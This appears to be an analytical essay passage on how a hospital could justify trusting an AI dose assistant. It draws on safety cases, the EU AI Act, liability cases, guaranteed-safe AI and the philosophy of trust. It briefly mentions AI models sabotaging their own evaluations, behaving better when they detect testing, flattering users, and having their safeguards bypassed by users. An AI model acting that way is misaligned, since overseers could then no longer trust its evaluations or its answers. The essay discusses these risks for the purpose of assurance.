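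The last row is the weakest part of the case. The training records show that nurses attended a course, but not that a nurse on a busy ward will connect the warning about liver disease with the patient in front of her. Like many people in the experiment by Bean and colleagues, she may not use correct information on the screen. The hospital could strengthen this part by running simulated drug rounds with patients who have liver disease and counting the warnings that nurses miss. It could also connect the software to patients' records, or narrow the claim to cover only the table's entry and leave the choice of dose to existing procedures.

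The case also needs a fifth claim, that these four hazards are the only ones that matter. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) point out in *Assurance 2.0* that arguing hazard by hazard establishes the top claim only if the list is complete. They want each step to follow deductively wherever possible, because this exposes missing assumptions. For instance, someone might notice that nurses on the children's ward can also open the assistant.

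### Weighing the evidence

Evidence can be consistent with a claim and still give little reason to believe it, because it would be just as likely if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore compare P(e | c), the probability of seeing evidence e if the claim c is true, with P(e | ¬c), its probability if c is false. One measure they describe, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)].

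Evidence has a weight of 1 if it could appear only when the claim is true, and 0 if it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Suppose the assistant's error rate is either 1 in 10,000, as its seller claims, or 1 in 500. The probability of no errors on a test of 300 questions would be 0.97 at the lower rate and 0.55 at the higher, so a perfect score has a weight of only 0.28. With 3,000 questions, the probabilities are 0.74 and 0.002, and the weight rises to 0.99.

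Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend asking the question informally rather than calculating an answer. In their example, engineers check a test oracle against the previous version of a system, and then the requirements change slightly. The old results provide no evidence about the changed requirements, so they have zero weight there. The same would apply to an automatic marker that the hospital had checked only against last year's formulary.

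Some researchers calculate a single figure for confidence in the whole assurance case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any such technique gives trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offer one worked example with a plausible answer rather than an experiment. A hospital should therefore distrust a supplier who claims to be 97 per cent confident in its safety case.

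### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

People who set out to argue that a product is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave called that case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. Critics of safety cases cite his complaint about a "culture of paper safety", which the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* repeats. But Haddon-Cave also concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft.

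Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and the best-known critic of safety cases, objects that they encourage confirmation bias, that developers often write them after finishing the design, and that they turn into paperwork. She has also suggested that a regulator who reads a persuasive case may adopt the developer's way of thinking instead of challenging it. Hobbs reports research suggesting that writing a case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

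Ladkin (2014) replied in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. A message in another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, says that assessors work in much the same way whether or not the rules require a safety case. These are experienced practitioners' observations, not studies, and they don't rule out that both kinds of assessor are biased.

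Other replies accept the problem and propose changes to the method. Hawkins wants authors to look for challenges after every step, while they can still change the design, and then to submit the case to independent review. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. The hospital could ask a pharmacist who opposed buying the dose assistant to write one.

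Nobody has good evidence that these remedies work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support the method in *Safety Cases*, but they call the evidence for its value poor and the worry about confirmation bias credible. They add that most other safety activities also lack such evidence, so safety cases should be compared with the alternatives, such as detailed standards. No detailed standard comparable to DO-178C exists for language models, which strengthens the argument for a safety case but also leaves its reviewers with less to check it against.

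### Safety cases for frontier models

AI developers have started to borrow the safety case method. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) proposed using it for catastrophic risks from AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

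According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), the proposal guards against confirmation bias by having a second employee look for flaws in the case and write a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run, and auditors get enough access to check the case's claims. The dissenter still works for OpenAI, so the dissenting report is less independent than an outside review.

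The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's training guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases. Under its rules, a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's leaders then proposed that every developer show it has adequate safeguards before its models cross a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence") reports that they left open how anyone would enforce this.

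*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the earlier work on frontier safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not just because it passed its final tests. OpenAI's proposal partly answers this criticism, since it applies during training.

Feakins and colleagues' other criticism matters more for systems that give information. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask why a model's fault should count as a hazard only once it does that much harm. For example, a model that flatters its users can reinforce their prejudices without causing a catastrophe.

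These frameworks do not include factual unreliability among their main dangers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. A risk must be both new and severe to qualify, so bad medical advice, which existed long before AI, does not. In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and sabotage its own evaluations. Its pilot risk report of October 2025 also dealt with sabotage. Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful manipulation, which is closer to factual unreliability but still distinct from it, since a model can manipulate people with true statements or mislead them by mistake.

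Developers measure factual errors, and some publish hallucination rates with new models. A hospital can use those figures, but it should not treat a favourable report on catastrophic risk as evidence that a model gives correct drug doses.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires accuracy, but only from systems it classes as high-risk. These must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and providers must declare the accuracy level and the metrics they used in the instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 15*). The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art (European Commission, *Recital 74*). The Act sets no figure, but it tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

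A hospital should therefore ask the provider for a separate rate of overdoses, which a single accuracy figure would hide.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. But people who know about this bias may still miss errors, so the hospital would still need its test with planted mistakes.

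These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish their work. A provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

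Many informational uses will stay outside the high-risk rules even then. Annex III lists AI that helps judges research facts and law, but not the same kind of tool used by lawyers, or chatbots that summarise the news.

Separate rules for general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, security or society as a whole, for example. Falsehoods spread on a large scale could in principle qualify, and the Act's preamble mentions the spread of false content, but the code of practice that developers can follow concentrates on four other risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Neither set of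 rules requires a general chatbot's answers to be true.

### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers these together with what EU rules call systemic risks. Under the California law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the risk arises in certain ways, such as a model helping with a weapon or escaping control. A chatbot that recommended a fatal dose to 60 patients in 60 different towns would not meet this definition.

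Audit laws could make developers' statements easier to trust. Illinois has one, SB 315. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, provides for a public register of AI auditors, where people can also report auditors' misconduct. An audit's usefulness to a hospital depends on what the auditor had to examine. For example, confirming that a developer followed its plan for preventing cyberattacks doesn't show how often the developer's model invents drug interactions.

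### Who pays for a false answer?

Courts deal with wrong information more directly, but usually after someone has suffered a loss. In November 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason he should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. So a company that gives customers information about its own services can't count on a citation to protect it.

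The American radio host Mark Walters unsuccessfully sued OpenAI after a journalist received a ChatGPT response falsely stating that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent or that Walters had been harmed. A Hamburg court was stricter in September 2025, issuing a preliminary order that forbade xAI to let its chatbot Grok repeat a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded.

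These cases involved different kinds of law, so they don't establish a general rule, but they suggest that a disclaimer helps a developer more when the reader doubted the answer than when he relied on it. A nurse who relies on a wrong dose is closer to Moffatt's position than to the journalist's, though a professional may also have a duty to check the answer.

Injured patients in Europe could also seek compensation under product liability law, which does not require them to prove negligence. A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product if it comes onto the market after 9 December 2026, but its preamble states that information is not a product. The EU's highest court ruled on a similar question under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper's health column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader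 suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Courts have yet to settle whether a chatbot that recommends 40 grams of paracetamol is defective software or, like the newspaper, only a source of wrong information.

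## Does justified trust require proof?

Regulators who accept tests and structured arguments instead of proof may be making a reasonable compromise, or they may be letting people rely on systems without good reason. Some researchers argue that the most dangerous AI systems need mathematical guarantees. Others reply that nobody can provide such guarantees for systems that deal with people, or that people already have good reason to trust many things nobody has proved safe, including most medicines. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can trust a machine at all.

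### The case for guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for mathematical guarantees. It argues, roughly, that some AI systems could do so much harm that their developers should have to show, to a very high standard, that the systems are safe. On this view, testing cannot meet that standard but a guarantee based on an explicit model of the world could, so developers should have to provide one above some level of risk.

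They mainly object that testing finds failures without showing that none remain. ChatGPT's developers tested it for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Conditions can also change after the test. A self-driving car might cover a million miles safely, but that record no longer predicts its safety if other drivers get used to the car and drive more aggressively around it. A capable system might even detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

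The guarantee has three components. The *world model*, an ambitious version of E, describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect everything around it. The *safety specification* is Φ, and the *verifier* shows how far the system satisfies Φ in that world. With a world model, Φ can cover outcomes as well as outputs. A hospital can prove that the screen never shows more than the table's maximum without modelling the ward, because that claim is only about outputs. To prove that no patient receives an overdose, it needs a model of what nurses do with the answer.

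Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. The levels for the verifier are:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests, at first improvised, then standardised, then generated at random from templates |
| 4–5 | Automated searches for failures, at first using only the system's outputs, then also its internal states |
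| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 8 | A search that can also report, after a limited time, how much it has not covered |
| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. A formal proof at level 9 qualifies because people can rely on a checker of a few hundred lines instead of reading the proof. The hospital's test of 3,000 questions would rank at about level 2. The BEAVER program, which bounds the probability that an oracle accepts a model's answer to one prompt, would reach level 9.

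Specifications range from level 0 to level 7. At level 2, another AI system interprets a requirement written in ordinary language. Level 3 covers hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties, and level 7 covers everything people might want in every situation. If BEAVER's oracle is a neural network that judges whether an answer is acceptable, its specification is at about level 2. With such a specification, a hospital could have a nearly perfect verifier and still know little about whether the answers are true.

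Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice, and note that whether advice does harm can depend on many kinds of facts about the world. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice that it *believes* to be harmful has the same problem as an honesty rule, since nobody can reliably tell what it believes. They also give the example of a medical diagnosis system whose specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, and whose world model is a model of the human body. Somebody would still have to formalise both. In another example, an AI system translates a program from one language to another, and the specification is that both programs do the same thing, which computer scientists can already write formally in simple cases.

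They give a formula for how an imperfect world model weakens a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe for those n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the hospital's model of how nurses read answers is wrong for at most one answer in 1,000. A proof then holds with probability at least about 0.90 if it covers 100 answers, and at least about 0.37 if it covers 1,000. To justify that value of ε by the 3/n rule, the hospital would need to watch nurses read about 3,000 answers without the model being wrong once. The guarantee would then depend on the same kind of sampling that Dalrymple and colleagues consider inadequate.

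They don't claim that proof is the only acceptable evidence. They describe safety cases that combine theory with testing, and want research on cheap tests to continue alongside research on guarantees. Their argument is about systems that could cause catastrophes. A wrong dose can kill a patient, but so can an infusion pump, and hospitals already use pumps that regulators approved without a complete proof. Anyone who applies the argument to the dose assistant has to explain why the assistant should meet a higher standard than the pump.

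### Does the difficulty only move?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used program that tests software with randomly generated inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification but thinks its supporters promise too much for AI. He argues that even with a world model, a specification and a verifier, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

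Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that every way of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect those assumptions. The model can also allow for uncertainty. Supporters of the approach add that the model doesn't have to be precise as long as it is never wrong. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof that a machine won't overheat.

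Both sides have a point, and which one matters more depends on whether the new problem is easier to check than the original. The hospital makes the problem much easier by replacing free text with a lookup program, because two pharmacists can check the doses in its 500 rows in a few days. But a proof that free-text answers never mislead anyone would depend on a model of nurses' minds, which is harder to inspect than the answers.

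Being cautious instead of precise has a drawback here too. A world model that never underestimates danger would have to assume that any patient might have liver disease, drink heavily or take another medicine containing paracetamol. A verifier might then be able to approve only very low doses or advice to ask a doctor.

A dispute about DNA synthesis illustrates the same problem. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that machines that synthesise DNA should come with proof that they cannot make anything dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that each sequence is safe for humans, which he said would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Supporters answer that the proof would only have to show that each sequence is on a list approved by a safety board. That is feasible, but the board has to judge which sequences are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues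 include both versions, describing machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens and, as a more ambitious aim, an AI system that verifies that the risk from any given sequence is below a set limit.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even AI models with only a few billion parameters are far too large to reason about. This is true of proofs about the arithmetic inside a network, but BEAVER avoids the problem by working from token probabilities. The two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to, because the proposal doesn't require anyone to analyse the network either. The verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

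Other critics raise problems specific to information. The developer of a chatbot cannot know who will read an answer, because the user may post it online or forward it to a stranger. A world model would have to include all those readers. A genuine photograph can also mislead people if someone attaches the wrong date to it. A user who receives a proof about a chatbot cannot easily tell whether the proof applies to the model answering her. Cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware might solve this last problem, if providers agreed to use them, but would not help with the other two.

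Some supporters of guaranteed safety accept that it isn't a promising approach for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. They recommend it for systems such as power grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well enough to model. There is therefore little dispute about AI that provides information as free text. The main disagreement is about how much other work people can formalise, and whether AI will help them do it in time. AI systems have made proofs much easier to produce, but there is less evidence that they can produce accurate models of biology or human behaviour. Critics want a working demonstration, and ARIA's programme, which might have provided one for physical systems, now concentrates on software.

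Hatfield-Dodds is happy for verified programs to replace machine learning wherever they do the job as well, but he expects that for some tasks they won't. The lookup program can replace the dose assistant for finding the maximum dose, but it cannot discuss a patient with three illnesses. The hospital still needs a reason to believe what the assistant says about such a patient.

### How mathematicians come to believe a proof

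The claim that justified trust requires proof assumes that proofs are what justify trust in mathematics. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) rejects this assumption, arguing that "a proof is only one step in the direction of confidence." A mathematician explains a proof to colleagues, who look for mistakes. If it survives, referees read it, other mathematicians restate it in their own terms, and some use it to prove other things. Confidence grows as more people test the result in different ways.

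An error in a published proof can go unnoticed for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match, and Percy Heawood found the flaw 11 years later. De Millo and colleagues describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who claimed to have proved contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's mistake. The Japanese group began to doubt its result only after a third group produced a new proof that supported the Americans.

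De Millo and colleagues concluded that verifying programs was bound to fail because nobody would read the long, dull proof that a program is correct, so the proof would never go through the process that makes a theorem believable. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier, gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED", and has to take the message on faith. They doubted that he would ever see that message, because they thought any real program would be too complex and imperfect to pass.

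The proofs of seL4 and other working systems have since refuted that prediction. De Millo and colleagues were right that almost nobody would read the proofs, but almost nobody needs to, because a small program checks them. People examine that program, and thousands of users rely on it and report its faults. The social process continues, but it now concerns the checker and the specification. In a *Letter to the Editor* later in 1979, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport credited the paper with some excellent observations but objected that it contrasted a sensible engineering approach with a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in. He admitted that there were quite a few such supporters.

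Another of their arguments has held up better. People's requirements for a program start out informal, so someone has to translate them into formal terms, and no proof can cover that step. The errors that researchers later found in the specifications of verified systems came from this step. De Millo and colleagues also feared a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe a system cannot fail remove the safeguards that would limit the damage if it did. They quoted the designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, who had made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified. A hospital that stopped reviewing doses because it had a proof of its display code would be making the same mistake.

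"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argues that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after many of them have read and checked it. A chatbot's answers usually don't get this scrutiny. Thousands of pharmacists read the same page of a printed drug reference, and any of them can report a misprint. An AI assistant that answers dosing questions writes a new answer for one nurse, and nobody else gets a chance to notice a mistake in it. The model's millions of users may discover that it is unreliable on some subject, but they have not checked her answer. A hospital could restore some of this scrutiny by storing answers that its pharmacists have corrected and showing the stored version whenever the same question comes up.

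### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

De Millo and colleagues mention that engineers used a numerical method, Reverse Cuthill–McKee, for years because it worked better than the original version, before anyone could prove that it was better. Doctors also often use treatments without knowing why they work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that they prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works.

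London argues that doctors can be justified in using an opaque algorithm if careful studies have shown that it is accurate for a particular task. He is responding to the view that people should trust a medical algorithm only if it can justify its recommendations by citing causes and principles, as an expert would. He argues that doctors don't hold their treatments to this standard. They are justified in prescribing a drug when careful studies show that it helps, even if they can't explain why. Such studies don't prove that a drug is safe, so his argument also counts against the general claim that justified trust requires proof.

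But comparable evidence may not exist for a language model. Aspirin will be the same molecule next year, whereas a provider can replace a model overnight. A drug trial also specifies the dose, the illness and who can take part, so doctors know roughly which patients the result applies to. The dose assistant might get a question about a headache tablet and then one about an injection for a newborn, and testing it on questions about headache tablets would provide very little evidence of how well it answers the one about the injection.

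A hospital can make the assistant more like a drug by fixing the model version and limiting the questions it accepts. It could then run a proper trial even without a definition of truth, because it could count harmful events instead of false sentences. For example, half of the wards might use the assistant while the rest use their existing reference works, and the hospital would compare how many serious dosing errors each group made.

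A changing model is a problem because such a trial must be large. Suppose one order in 1,000 currently contains a serious error and the assistant would halve this rate. By the standard formula, the trial would need about 47,000 orders in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. If nurses place 50,000 orders a year, the trial would take nearly two years, and longer if errors cluster in certain wards. The provider might well have withdrawn the model by then. Several hospitals could finish sooner by running the trial together, but they would all have to keep using the same version.

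Trials can also produce unwelcome results. In a randomised experiment by Bean and colleagues, language models did not help people choose what to do, although the models scored highly when tested alone. Anyone who accepts London's argument should give more weight to the experiment than to those scores.

Durán and Jongsma's *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) develops a general theory, *computational reliabilism*, of why people can be justified in believing the output of an opaque system. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives the right result most of the time, even if she doesn't understand the process. Proof would be one way to establish that reliability, but her evidence can also include validation studies, the system's past performance and the judgement of experts who know the field.

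The theory works best for a system with one narrow task, such as detecting tumours in a particular kind of scan. For a language model, somebody has to decide which process the reliability figure describes. The dose assistant might have a good overall record but be unreliable about rare medicines, so a nurse who asks about one cannot use the overall figure to justify believing the answer. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It affects every theory that bases justification on reliability, and it is worse for a system that people can ask about anything, because for many kinds of question nobody has measured how reliable the system is.

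Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, object that a good reason to believe a result is not always a good reason to act on it. A pharmacy student revising for an exam is justified in believing an answer from a source that is right 99.5 per cent of the time. A nurse may not be justified in relying on the same source to give an injection that would kill the patient in the other 0.5 per cent of cases, especially if she can check the dose in a minute. Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable result doesn't settle what a doctor should do. In *Response to our reviewers*, they say that one worry several critics shared was whether reliability is enough for trust.

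### Reliance and testimony

If trusting something only means being ready to rely on it, people can trust a clock or a language model. Many philosophers use the word more narrowly. For them, trust includes expecting the other party to care about one's dependence or honour a commitment. A nurse who relies on the ward clock is annoyed if it stops. If she asks a pharmacist what dose to give and later learns that he guessed, she may feel betrayed, because he knew she was depending on him and didn't bother to check. A language model has no commitments to honour, so people cannot trust it in this narrower sense, though they can rely on it.

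Other philosophers accept a broader kind of trust that machines can earn. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects what evidence a user needs. The nurse can reasonably trust a new pharmacist before he has any record at the hospital, because he has professional duties and could lose his licence. The dose assistant has no such duties or licence, so her reasons for relying on it must come from evidence of how well it performs. She may forget this if a chatbot apologises for its mistakes and expresses concern for the patient.

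A comparison with testimony leads to a similar conclusion. Testimony is the philosophers' term for learning something from another person's word, and it is the source of most of what people know about medicine, law and history. Some philosophers hold that a listener always needs evidence that the speaker is reliable. Others hold that people may believe what they are told unless they have a reason for doubt, since they could hardly learn anything otherwise. A common explanation for this default is that a speaker vouches for what she says. A listener can ask her how she knows and blame her if she was careless.

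Nobody vouches for a chatbot's answer in this way. Its developer typically warns that it makes mistakes, and if a user asks the chatbot how it knows, it generates more text that may be just as unreliable. So even philosophers who think people may believe one another by default have little reason to think the same of a language model. The user has to treat its answer more like a reading from an instrument, which is only worth believing if somebody has tested it on similar cases. This is easy to forget because the answer reads like something a person would say.

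Model output can also become testimony when a person passes it on. Birmingham's safety advisory group read in a police report about a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place, an error that came from Copilot. People normally assume that the police have checked what they write, so the report gave the claim an authority it would not have had as a chatbot's answer. But the report also meant that Members of Parliament had somebody to question.

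Holding people to account can make them more careful next time, and it can provide compensation, as it did for Air Canada's customer. But it gives the nurse a better reason to believe a particular answer only if the person who vouches for it has checked it, as when a pharmacist compares the assistant's answer with the table before signing it. If he signs 200 answers a day without reading them, the nurse knows who is responsible for a wrong dose, but his signature does not make a wrong dose less likely.
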